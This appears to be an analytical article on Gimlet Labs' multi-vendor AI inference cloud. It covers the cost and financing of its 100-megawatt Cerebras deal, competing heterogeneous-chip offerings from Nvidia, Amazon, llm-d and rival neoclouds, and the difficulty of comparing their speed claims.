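Sapphire Ventures' *Backing Gimlet Labs* repeats the claim that the company has billions of dollars in contracts. An investor of that size has probably seen at least a summary of them, so customers most likely did sign contracts worth a total of $2 billion or more. But Gimlet's $3 billion valuation would be low for a software company that had billions in firm orders and kept most of the money as profit. The investors probably expected hardware costs to take up much of the revenue, or doubted that all of it would arrive.

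### What 100 megawatts costs

On September 28, Gimlet and Cerebras announced that Cerebras would supply Gimlet with CS-4 systems that together draw roughly 100 megawatts. Feldman told Cherney that deliveries would take one to two years. Gimlet plans to offer the systems in its cloud in 2027 and will maintain and operate them. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

The target is up to 3,000 tokens per second, according to Lagonsin. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 for the CS-4 on gpt-oss-120b, up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. That makes the target modest for a model of that size but ambitious for the frontier models Gimlet says it wants to run. If a CS-4 rack draws 150 kilowatts, 100 megawatts would power about 670 racks with 2,000 wafers in total. Each wafer holds 44 GB, so a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would fill eight racks, not counting the KV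 cache, and Gimlet could run about 80 copies.

The best public estimate of the cost comes from Xie and colleagues, who studied the CS-3. In May 2026 they estimated that the parts for one rack, including a server that stores unused caches, cost $450,000, up from their estimate of $350,000 before memory prices rose. At 25 kilowatts per rack, that comes to $18 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion for 100 megawatts.

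This could be far too high for the CS-4. If a wafer uses twice the power and its parts cost the same as before, the cost per megawatt halves. But Cerebras charges more than its parts cost. The last column of the table assumes a 40% gross margin, so parts and production make up 60% of the price.

| Basis | Parts per megawatt | Parts for 100 megawatts | Price at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3 estimate | $18 million | $1.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
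| Same parts cost per wafer, twice the power | $9 million | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

As a rough check, 100 megawatts at the OpenAI deal's price of $27 million per megawatt would cost $2.7 billion, which is within the range. That price probably includes data center space and operation for several years, since Xie and colleagues describe Cerebras as having to secure the 750 megawatts itself. The hardware alone should cost less, so the true figure may well be in the lower half of the range. A large order might also get a discount.

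These figures exclude the building, the electricity and the GPUs that would work with the Cerebras systems. They are also based on all 100 megawatts going to the computers, so the order is smaller if some of that power is for cooling.

Gimlet's $300 million round would pay for 10% to 20% of the hardware. If lenders covered 80%, Gimlet would still need to put in $300 million to $600 million, and even the low end would leave nothing from the round for salaries or GPUs. Filling the two-gigawatt pipeline with Cerebras systems would cost $30 billion to $60 billion at the same prices.

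The cost of the hardware also implies a minimum value for the contracts. Spread over four years without interest, the hardware costs $375 million to $750 million a year. The executive said hardware is usually 70% of a neocloud's annual costs. At that share, total costs would be $540 million to $1.1 billion a year, or $2.1 billion to $4.3 billion over four years. Contracts worth "billions" could therefore be just enough to pay for this one deployment.

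### Who pays, and who loses if demand falls

Gimlet does not need all the money at once, because the systems will arrive over one to two years and it can pay for them as they arrive. It may not need to buy them at all. "Supply" could mean a sale, a lease or an arrangement in which Cerebras keeps the machines and shares the revenue with Gimlet.

| Who owns the machines | Who pays at the start | Who loses if demand falls |
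|---|---|---|
| Gimlet, with loans | Mostly the lenders | Gimlet's shareholders first, then the lenders |
| A leasing company or infrastructure fund | The fund | Gimlet until the lease ends, or the fund if Gimlet can't pay |
| Cerebras | Cerebras | Cerebras, except for any payments that Gimlet has guaranteed |
| A large customer | The customer | The customer, while Gimlet loses its fee |

A take-or-pay contract would shift the risk in the first three rows to the customer for the length of the contract. It would also make borrowing easier, because the lender could rely on the customer's finances instead of Gimlet's. The arrangement works best with a large, profitable customer such as a hyperscaler. Asgar named AI startups as the buyers for the Cerebras capacity, and their contracts would offer less protection because many of them depend on investors' money themselves and could fail in the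 same downturn that reduced demand.

Cerebras has a good reason to help with the financing. It lists its dependence on a few customers, including OpenAI, among its main business risks, and Gimlet gives it another customer. But it also lists its history of losses and its need for capital, so it can't easily finance a billion dollars of equipment for every new customer. If Cerebras did help, it would want its systems to stay in use, and Gimlet would have less freedom to move work to another vendor's chips when those were cheaper. Gimlet's executive criticized other neoclouds for a similar dependence.

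There is plenty of money for AI data centers in general. Raghuram and colleagues write that Nvidia is working with financial partners to mobilize more than $500 billion for "AI factories". But Nvidia presumably wants that money to buy Nvidia hardware. Lenders also have more experience with GPUs, which they could sell or rent to many other companies if the borrower failed. A CS-4 has fewer potential buyers. A lender would probably ask Gimlet for a higher interest rate, a larger down payment or a firm contract with a customer.

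Demand for speed looked strong in 2026. Xie and colleagues report that their firm spent 80% of its AI budget in April on the fast mode of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which cost six times as much as the normal mode for 2.5 times the speed. Many of the firm's engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. This is only one company of heavy users, but it shows that some customers will accept a price increase much larger than the gain in speed.

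Gimlet's plan depends on that premium lasting for years, because its hardware costs are mostly fixed. Suppose its Cerebras capacity costs $540 million a year and brings in $650 million, a profit of $110 million. A 20% fall in revenue would turn that profit into a $20 million loss, and a 40% fall would turn it into a $150 million loss. Two years of the larger loss would equal the whole Series B. Revenue could fall that much even if AI use didn't, if tuned GPUs came close to the speed of Gimlet's cloud and Gimlet had to lower its prices.

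## Who else splits models across different chips?

Gimlet is no longer the only company that splits AI models across different vendors' chips. Cerebras has done so in its public cloud since November 2026, using AMD's GPUs for prefill and its own chips for decode. Nvidia and Amazon each have a second kind of chip to pair with their main one. Gimlet's best remaining advantage is that it can combine chips from any of these companies, but more and more competitors can buy the same chips.

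### Was Gimlet the first, or the only one?

Gimlet Labs now describes its cloud more modestly. Its March release called the product the "industry's only multi-silicon inference cloud", and SiliconANGLE reported the claim as the world's "first and only". By September, Gimlet had changed this to "industry's first", and Asgar and colleagues wrote that they "are building" the first such cloud.

If the phrase just means a cloud with more than one kind of AI chip, Amazon got there years before Gimlet existed, because it has long rented out Nvidia's GPUs alongside its own accelerators. A fairer test follows what Gimlet says it does:

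1. Different phases or parts of one model run on different kinds of chip.
2. The chips come from different vendors.
3. Customers can buy the result as a service.

Amazon came closest to passing this test before Gimlet's March announcement. Ten days earlier, Amazon (2026) announced a service that would run prefill on its Trainium chips and decode on Cerebras's CS-3. It was due within "the next couple of months" on Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling AI models over the internet. But in August, Cerebras told investors it expected the launch in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Cerebras电话会* (杨), a Chinese account of the call. So "only" may well have been true in March.

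The claim was false by November 17 at the latest, when Talpade announced that the combination of AMD and Cerebras chips was in production on Cerebras's cloud. This combination passes all three parts of the test. The two companies had announced their partnership in July (Shilov, 2026, *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*).

Gimlet's claim to be first is harder to judge. The company had private deployments with Cerebras by October and may have run other mixed systems for customers before that. But its March and September announcements don't describe a particular customer's model running across two vendors' chips, so outsiders can't tell when it first offered this kind of service. A competitor, General Compute, also claimed to be first, calling itself "the world's first heterogeneous inference cloud" on October 27.

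### Nvidia's second chip

Nvidia's Dynamo is open-source software that coordinates inference across many machines. It can send a request to one group of chips for prefill and another for decode, and transfer the KV cache between them. When both groups use identical GPUs, this is ordinary disaggregation. Nvidia got a second kind of chip for Dynamo by licensing technology from Groq, in a deal that 3DTested puts at $20 billion.

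The result is the Groq 3 LPX, which NVIDIA said was in full production in August 2026. NVIDIA designed it to work with Vera Rubin, its newest generation of GPUs. The table compares one rack of each, using figures from 3DTested and NVIDIA.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 GPUs | 256 Groq chips |
| Fast memory | 20.7 TB of HBM | 0.128 TB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,600 TB/s | 40,000 TB/s |

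The Groq rack has 25 times the bandwidth of the GPU rack but less than 1% of the memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need eight Groq racks to hold all its weights.

Nvidia lists three ways to divide the work: prefill on GPUs and decode on Groq chips, attention on GPUs and the feed-forward part on Groq chips, or a draft model on Groq chips and the large model on GPUs. Asgar and colleagues describe the same three in their September post, so the methods don't set Gimlet apart. Separating attention from the feed-forward part requires very short network delays, which gives Nvidia an advantage because it controls the hardware and software on both sides.

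None of this passes the second part of the test, because Nvidia supplies both chips. But on December 1, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a system that uses Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 for decode, with Dynamo coordinating them. The system is due in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026, and installation in customers' data centers has begun. The companies plan to move to Vera Rubin and the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.

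This is probably the most direct threat to Gimlet so far. Gimlet also plans to sell a combination of GPUs and Cerebras systems in 2027, and its customers will now be able to get one that both chipmakers support.

### Amazon builds its own

On the same day, Amazon announced Trainium3SR, which pairs Amazon's Trainium3 chip with its new SRAM chip. Trainium3 does prefill and the SRAM chip does decode. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Trainium3SR is in limited preview, with more capacity to follow over the next few months.

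The new chip does the job that Amazon had announced for Cerebras in March. Amazon may still offer both, since Talpade listed Amazon's cloud division, AWS, among Cerebras's early-access partners two weeks before the announcement. But according to 杨, none of the $25.4 billion in future contracted revenue that Cerebras reported in August was from AWS or any other hyperscaler.

Amazon's pair could also reach customers outside its cloud. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon will start selling Trainium chips to other companies in 2027. Gimlet, which has no Amazon chips in its mix so far, could then add Trainium. But Amazon might also sell both halves together, as Nvidia does.

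### The open-source alternative

An operator with several kinds of chip can also use llm-d, a free program for running language models on many servers. It builds on vLLM, which runs the model on each machine, and Kubernetes, which manages programs across a data center. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts widely used infrastructure projects, accepted llm-d in March 2026 as a "Sandbox" project, the foundation's earliest stage. CNCF's *llm-d* lists support for accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, and for separating prefill from decode.

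Version 0.7 of llm-d added support for chips from Rebellions, a South Korean company, and llm-d describes it as the first release with tested software and instructions for every supported platform. Some functions work on only some of the supported chips. According to llm-d's *Feature Matrix*, the basic setup works on Nvidia, AMD and Google chips, two kinds of Intel accelerator and ordinary CPUs. A more precise way of sending requests to machines that already hold the relevant cache works only on Nvidia chips and one of the Intel types.

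Mixing vendors in one cluster is also easier than splitting one model between them. Kannan describes a test at NxtGen, an Indian cloud provider with accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, that compared llm-d with round-robin scheduling, which gives each machine the next request in turn. Suppose a fast machine can handle three requests per second and a slow one can handle one. Round-robin sends them equal numbers, so a queue builds up at the slow machine once the total passes two per second. A scheduler that accounts for their speeds can reach four, and each request can still run entirely on one vendor's chip.

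Intel has demonstrated llm-d running prefill and decode on different hardware platforms. A capable engineering team could build on that work without paying Gimlet. It would have more trouble with SRAM-centric chips from companies such as Cerebras and d-Matrix, which are missing from llm-d's lists. Kannan also writes that most production clusters still use a single vendor because that is the simplest setup. Many operators evidently don't yet think the savings justify the extra work, even when the software is free.

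### Rival clouds

General Compute's pitch is the most similar to Gimlet's. It buys chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Positron, installs them alongside GPUs in rented data center space, and sells a guaranteed number of tokens per second. Its software matches each of an agent's model calls to a suitable chip. This is simpler than splitting a single call across chips, but General Compute could offer that too because it has early access to Cerebras's system.

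General Compute raised $100 million in October at a valuation of $800 million and has a separate $400 million loan facility for hardware. Nexithon Technologies' *General Compute Raises $100M to Sell Inference by the Token* (2026) reports that one customer accounts for more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. But the first major deployments are due only in early 2027, so much of that is probably money the customer has agreed to pay for capacity that doesn't exist yet. The company's speed claims also call for caution, because its press release says "up to 40x faster than GPUs" under the headline and "up to 20x faster" further down.

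Marlowe, founded in May 2026 by two former Microsoft executives, calls itself a "multi-silicon AI factory". It chooses one main type of accelerator for each site. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Marlowe's $277M and the Multi-Silicon Bet on AI Inference* (2026), the first site will use chips from the startup Etched and is due to open in December, mainly for a large AI coding company. The second will use AMD's chips and is due in the second quarter of 2027. Marlowe expects gains of 10% to 20% each in chips, networking, power management and software to compound into two to three times more output per watt and per dollar. Four gains of 10% compound to 1.46 times and four gains of 20% to 2.07 times, so tripling output would require further gains.

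Other competitors start from software for GPUs. Sacra's company profile lists Fireworks AI, Baseten, Together AI, Modal and RunPod as Gimlet's closest commercial rivals. Baseten already lets customers choose different hardware for each step of a task, although mostly among GPUs. Fireworks offers more models than Gimlet, and it too has early access to Cerebras's system. llm-d's developers run some of their nightly tests on CoreWeave, a much larger cloud that mainly rents out Nvidia GPUs, but those tests use Nvidia's CUDA software, so they don't show that CoreWeave sells a mixed service.

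### Why the speeds are hard to compare

| System | Model | Input length | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 100,000 tokens | 3,431 (median) |
| Trainium3 alone | Amazon Ergo | Not stated | 400 |
| Trainium3 with the SRAM chip | Amazon Ergo | Not stated | Up to 2,200 (peak) |
| Gimlet with Cerebras | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 3,000 (target) |

The Groq result is the best evidence in the table because Artificial Analysis measured it. But the model was Gemma 4 31B, which is small. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 31 GB and fit easily in one Groq rack. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token.

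Multiplying each speed by the number of parameters the model uses per token roughly adjusts for this. By that measure, Amazon's system processes about 121 trillion parameters per second, and Nvidia's processes 106 trillion if Gemma uses all its parameters for every token. The Groq chips' apparent lead disappears, but this doesn't show that Amazon's system is better. Amazon's figure is a peak and may come from a much shorter input, and either system may have used a draft model.

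Both Ergo figures are for the same model. Adding the second chip made the model run up to 5.5 times as fast, which is within Gimlet's claimed range of 3 to 10. Dotson doesn't say whether the two systems used the same power or served the same number of users, so the figure can't confirm Gimlet's claim of a speedup at equal power.

Gimlet's target of 3,000 tokens per second, which Lagonsin reported in October, can't be ranked against these results without knowing which model it applies to. It would be slower than the Groq result if the model were the size of Gemma, and faster than Amazon's if it were the size of Ergo.

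Comparing the companies' figures for output per megawatt doesn't show which system is more efficient, because they use different baselines and models of different sizes. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin with Groq chips produces 35 times as much per megawatt as its older Blackwell GPUs do alone, on trillion-parameter models. Part of that gain comes from the newer GPUs. If Vera Rubin alone produced five times as much per megawatt as Blackwell at the same speed, for example, the Groq chips would account for a factor of seven. Cerebras's fivefold gain from adding AMD GPUs is relative to Cerebras hardware alone, on a model about a tenth of the size.

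### Can an independent company last?

Gimlet's main argument for its future is that it is neutral among chipmakers. Nvidia and Amazon each earn more if a customer buys both kinds of chip from them, while Gimlet can recommend whatever is cheapest for the job. This could be valuable, because small changes in price can change which arrangement is best, as they did in the comparison of B200s and Gaudi 3s. But neutrality is less rare than it was in March. Cerebras now works with AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, and General Compute buys from three makers of specialized chips. Gimlet will also be less neutral once it has 100 megawatts of Cerebras systems to keep in use.

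Gimlet could answer that every cloud has to commit to some hardware, and that its software reduces the risk. Asgar and colleagues write that if one type of chip is full, the system can run more decode on other free hardware. That helps when the fastest chips are overbooked, but not when they sit idle, which costs more.

A second argument is that few engineers can make unfamiliar chips work in production. Dan Lewis, Marlowe's chief executive, says that nobody can plug in a new chip and expect it to produce tokens: "You have to go do the work." Sacra's *Gimlet as chip vendor enabler* adds that chipmakers need this work as much as chip buyers do, which makes them a second group of customers for Gimlet. A startup with an excellent chip may still lose sales if popular models run badly on it.

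But Cerebras has already done much of that work itself. According to Talpade, Cerebras's partners can take a complete system, including the software that routes requests and moves the cache, or use only the decode part with their own software. Gimlet, one of those partners, can still offer more complicated splits, but Talpade argues that separating prefill from decode is best for very high speeds, and Asgar and colleagues agree that it gives the lowest latency. So the customers who care most about speed want the split that Cerebras now supplies ready-made. Gimlet's engineering is more useful for chips whose makers have less software, such as d-Matrix's. Those makers may need Gimlet less as they grow, though new chipmakers keep appearing.

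Nvidia's ability to sell everything together is a bigger threat. A buyer can get the GPUs, the Groq chips and Dynamo from one company, which also has to fix any problems between them. Gimlet has to save its customers enough to cover its own fee and the trouble of dealing with another supplier. Its best answer is price. Xie and colleagues write that Amazon's competitors in the chip business charge "huge markups", so a company that can mix in cheaper chips could undercut Nvidia's package. Nvidia could narrow that gap by lowering its prices if it started losing customers.

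The largest customers can also build their own systems. Amazon has now done so, and OpenAI has designed an inference chip called Jalapeño in addition to buying from Cerebras. A lab that designs a chip needs engineers who can write software for it, and it knows what its next model will require before any supplier does. But each new chip also makes the lab's fleet more varied. OpenAI reportedly hired Gimlet to help with Cerebras chips despite having plenty of engineers. This is evidence that labs will seek, and perhaps pay for, specialist help at busy times, but not that they will move their models to Gimlet's cloud.

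Smaller AI companies are a more natural market for Gimlet's cloud. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* explains that splitting prefill from decode works best for large, stable workloads, and that most customers have a changing mix of workloads, for which keeping the two stages together is often better. A single startup would struggle to keep both kinds of chip busy, but a cloud that combines many startups' requests has steadier demand. Amazon can combine far more requests than Gimlet can, but it will probably favor its own chips.

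New generations of hardware add to the work every year. If Gimlet supported three kinds of GPU for prefill and three other chips for decode, there would be nine possible pairs, and adding one of each would bring the total to 16. A shared compiler reduces the code needed for each chip, but someone still has to test the pairs that customers use. Plans can also change before a product ships. StorageReview concludes that the Groq rack replaced CPX, an earlier Nvidia design for processing long inputs, so anyone who had prepared software for a CPX rack would have had to start again. Nvidia can coordinate such changes internally, while Gimlet has to react to them. AI-written kernels should make adapting easier, but competitors can use AI too.

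Gimlet would reply that its customers would face the same work without it, and that it can do the work once for all of them. The argument is good if many customers want the same combinations. But if most of them settle on Nvidia's GPUs with Groq or Cerebras chips, the chipmakers will do the testing themselves.

Two of Gimlet's investors have also backed its competitors. Eclipse, which invested in both of Gimlet's large rounds, led an early round for Marlowe, and Eclipse's founder is Marlowe's executive chairman. 645 Ventures joined General Compute's October round less than two months after investing in Gimlet. Venture capital firms often avoid backing direct competitors, so both probably expect that the market will support several such companies or that the companies will end up serving different parts of it.
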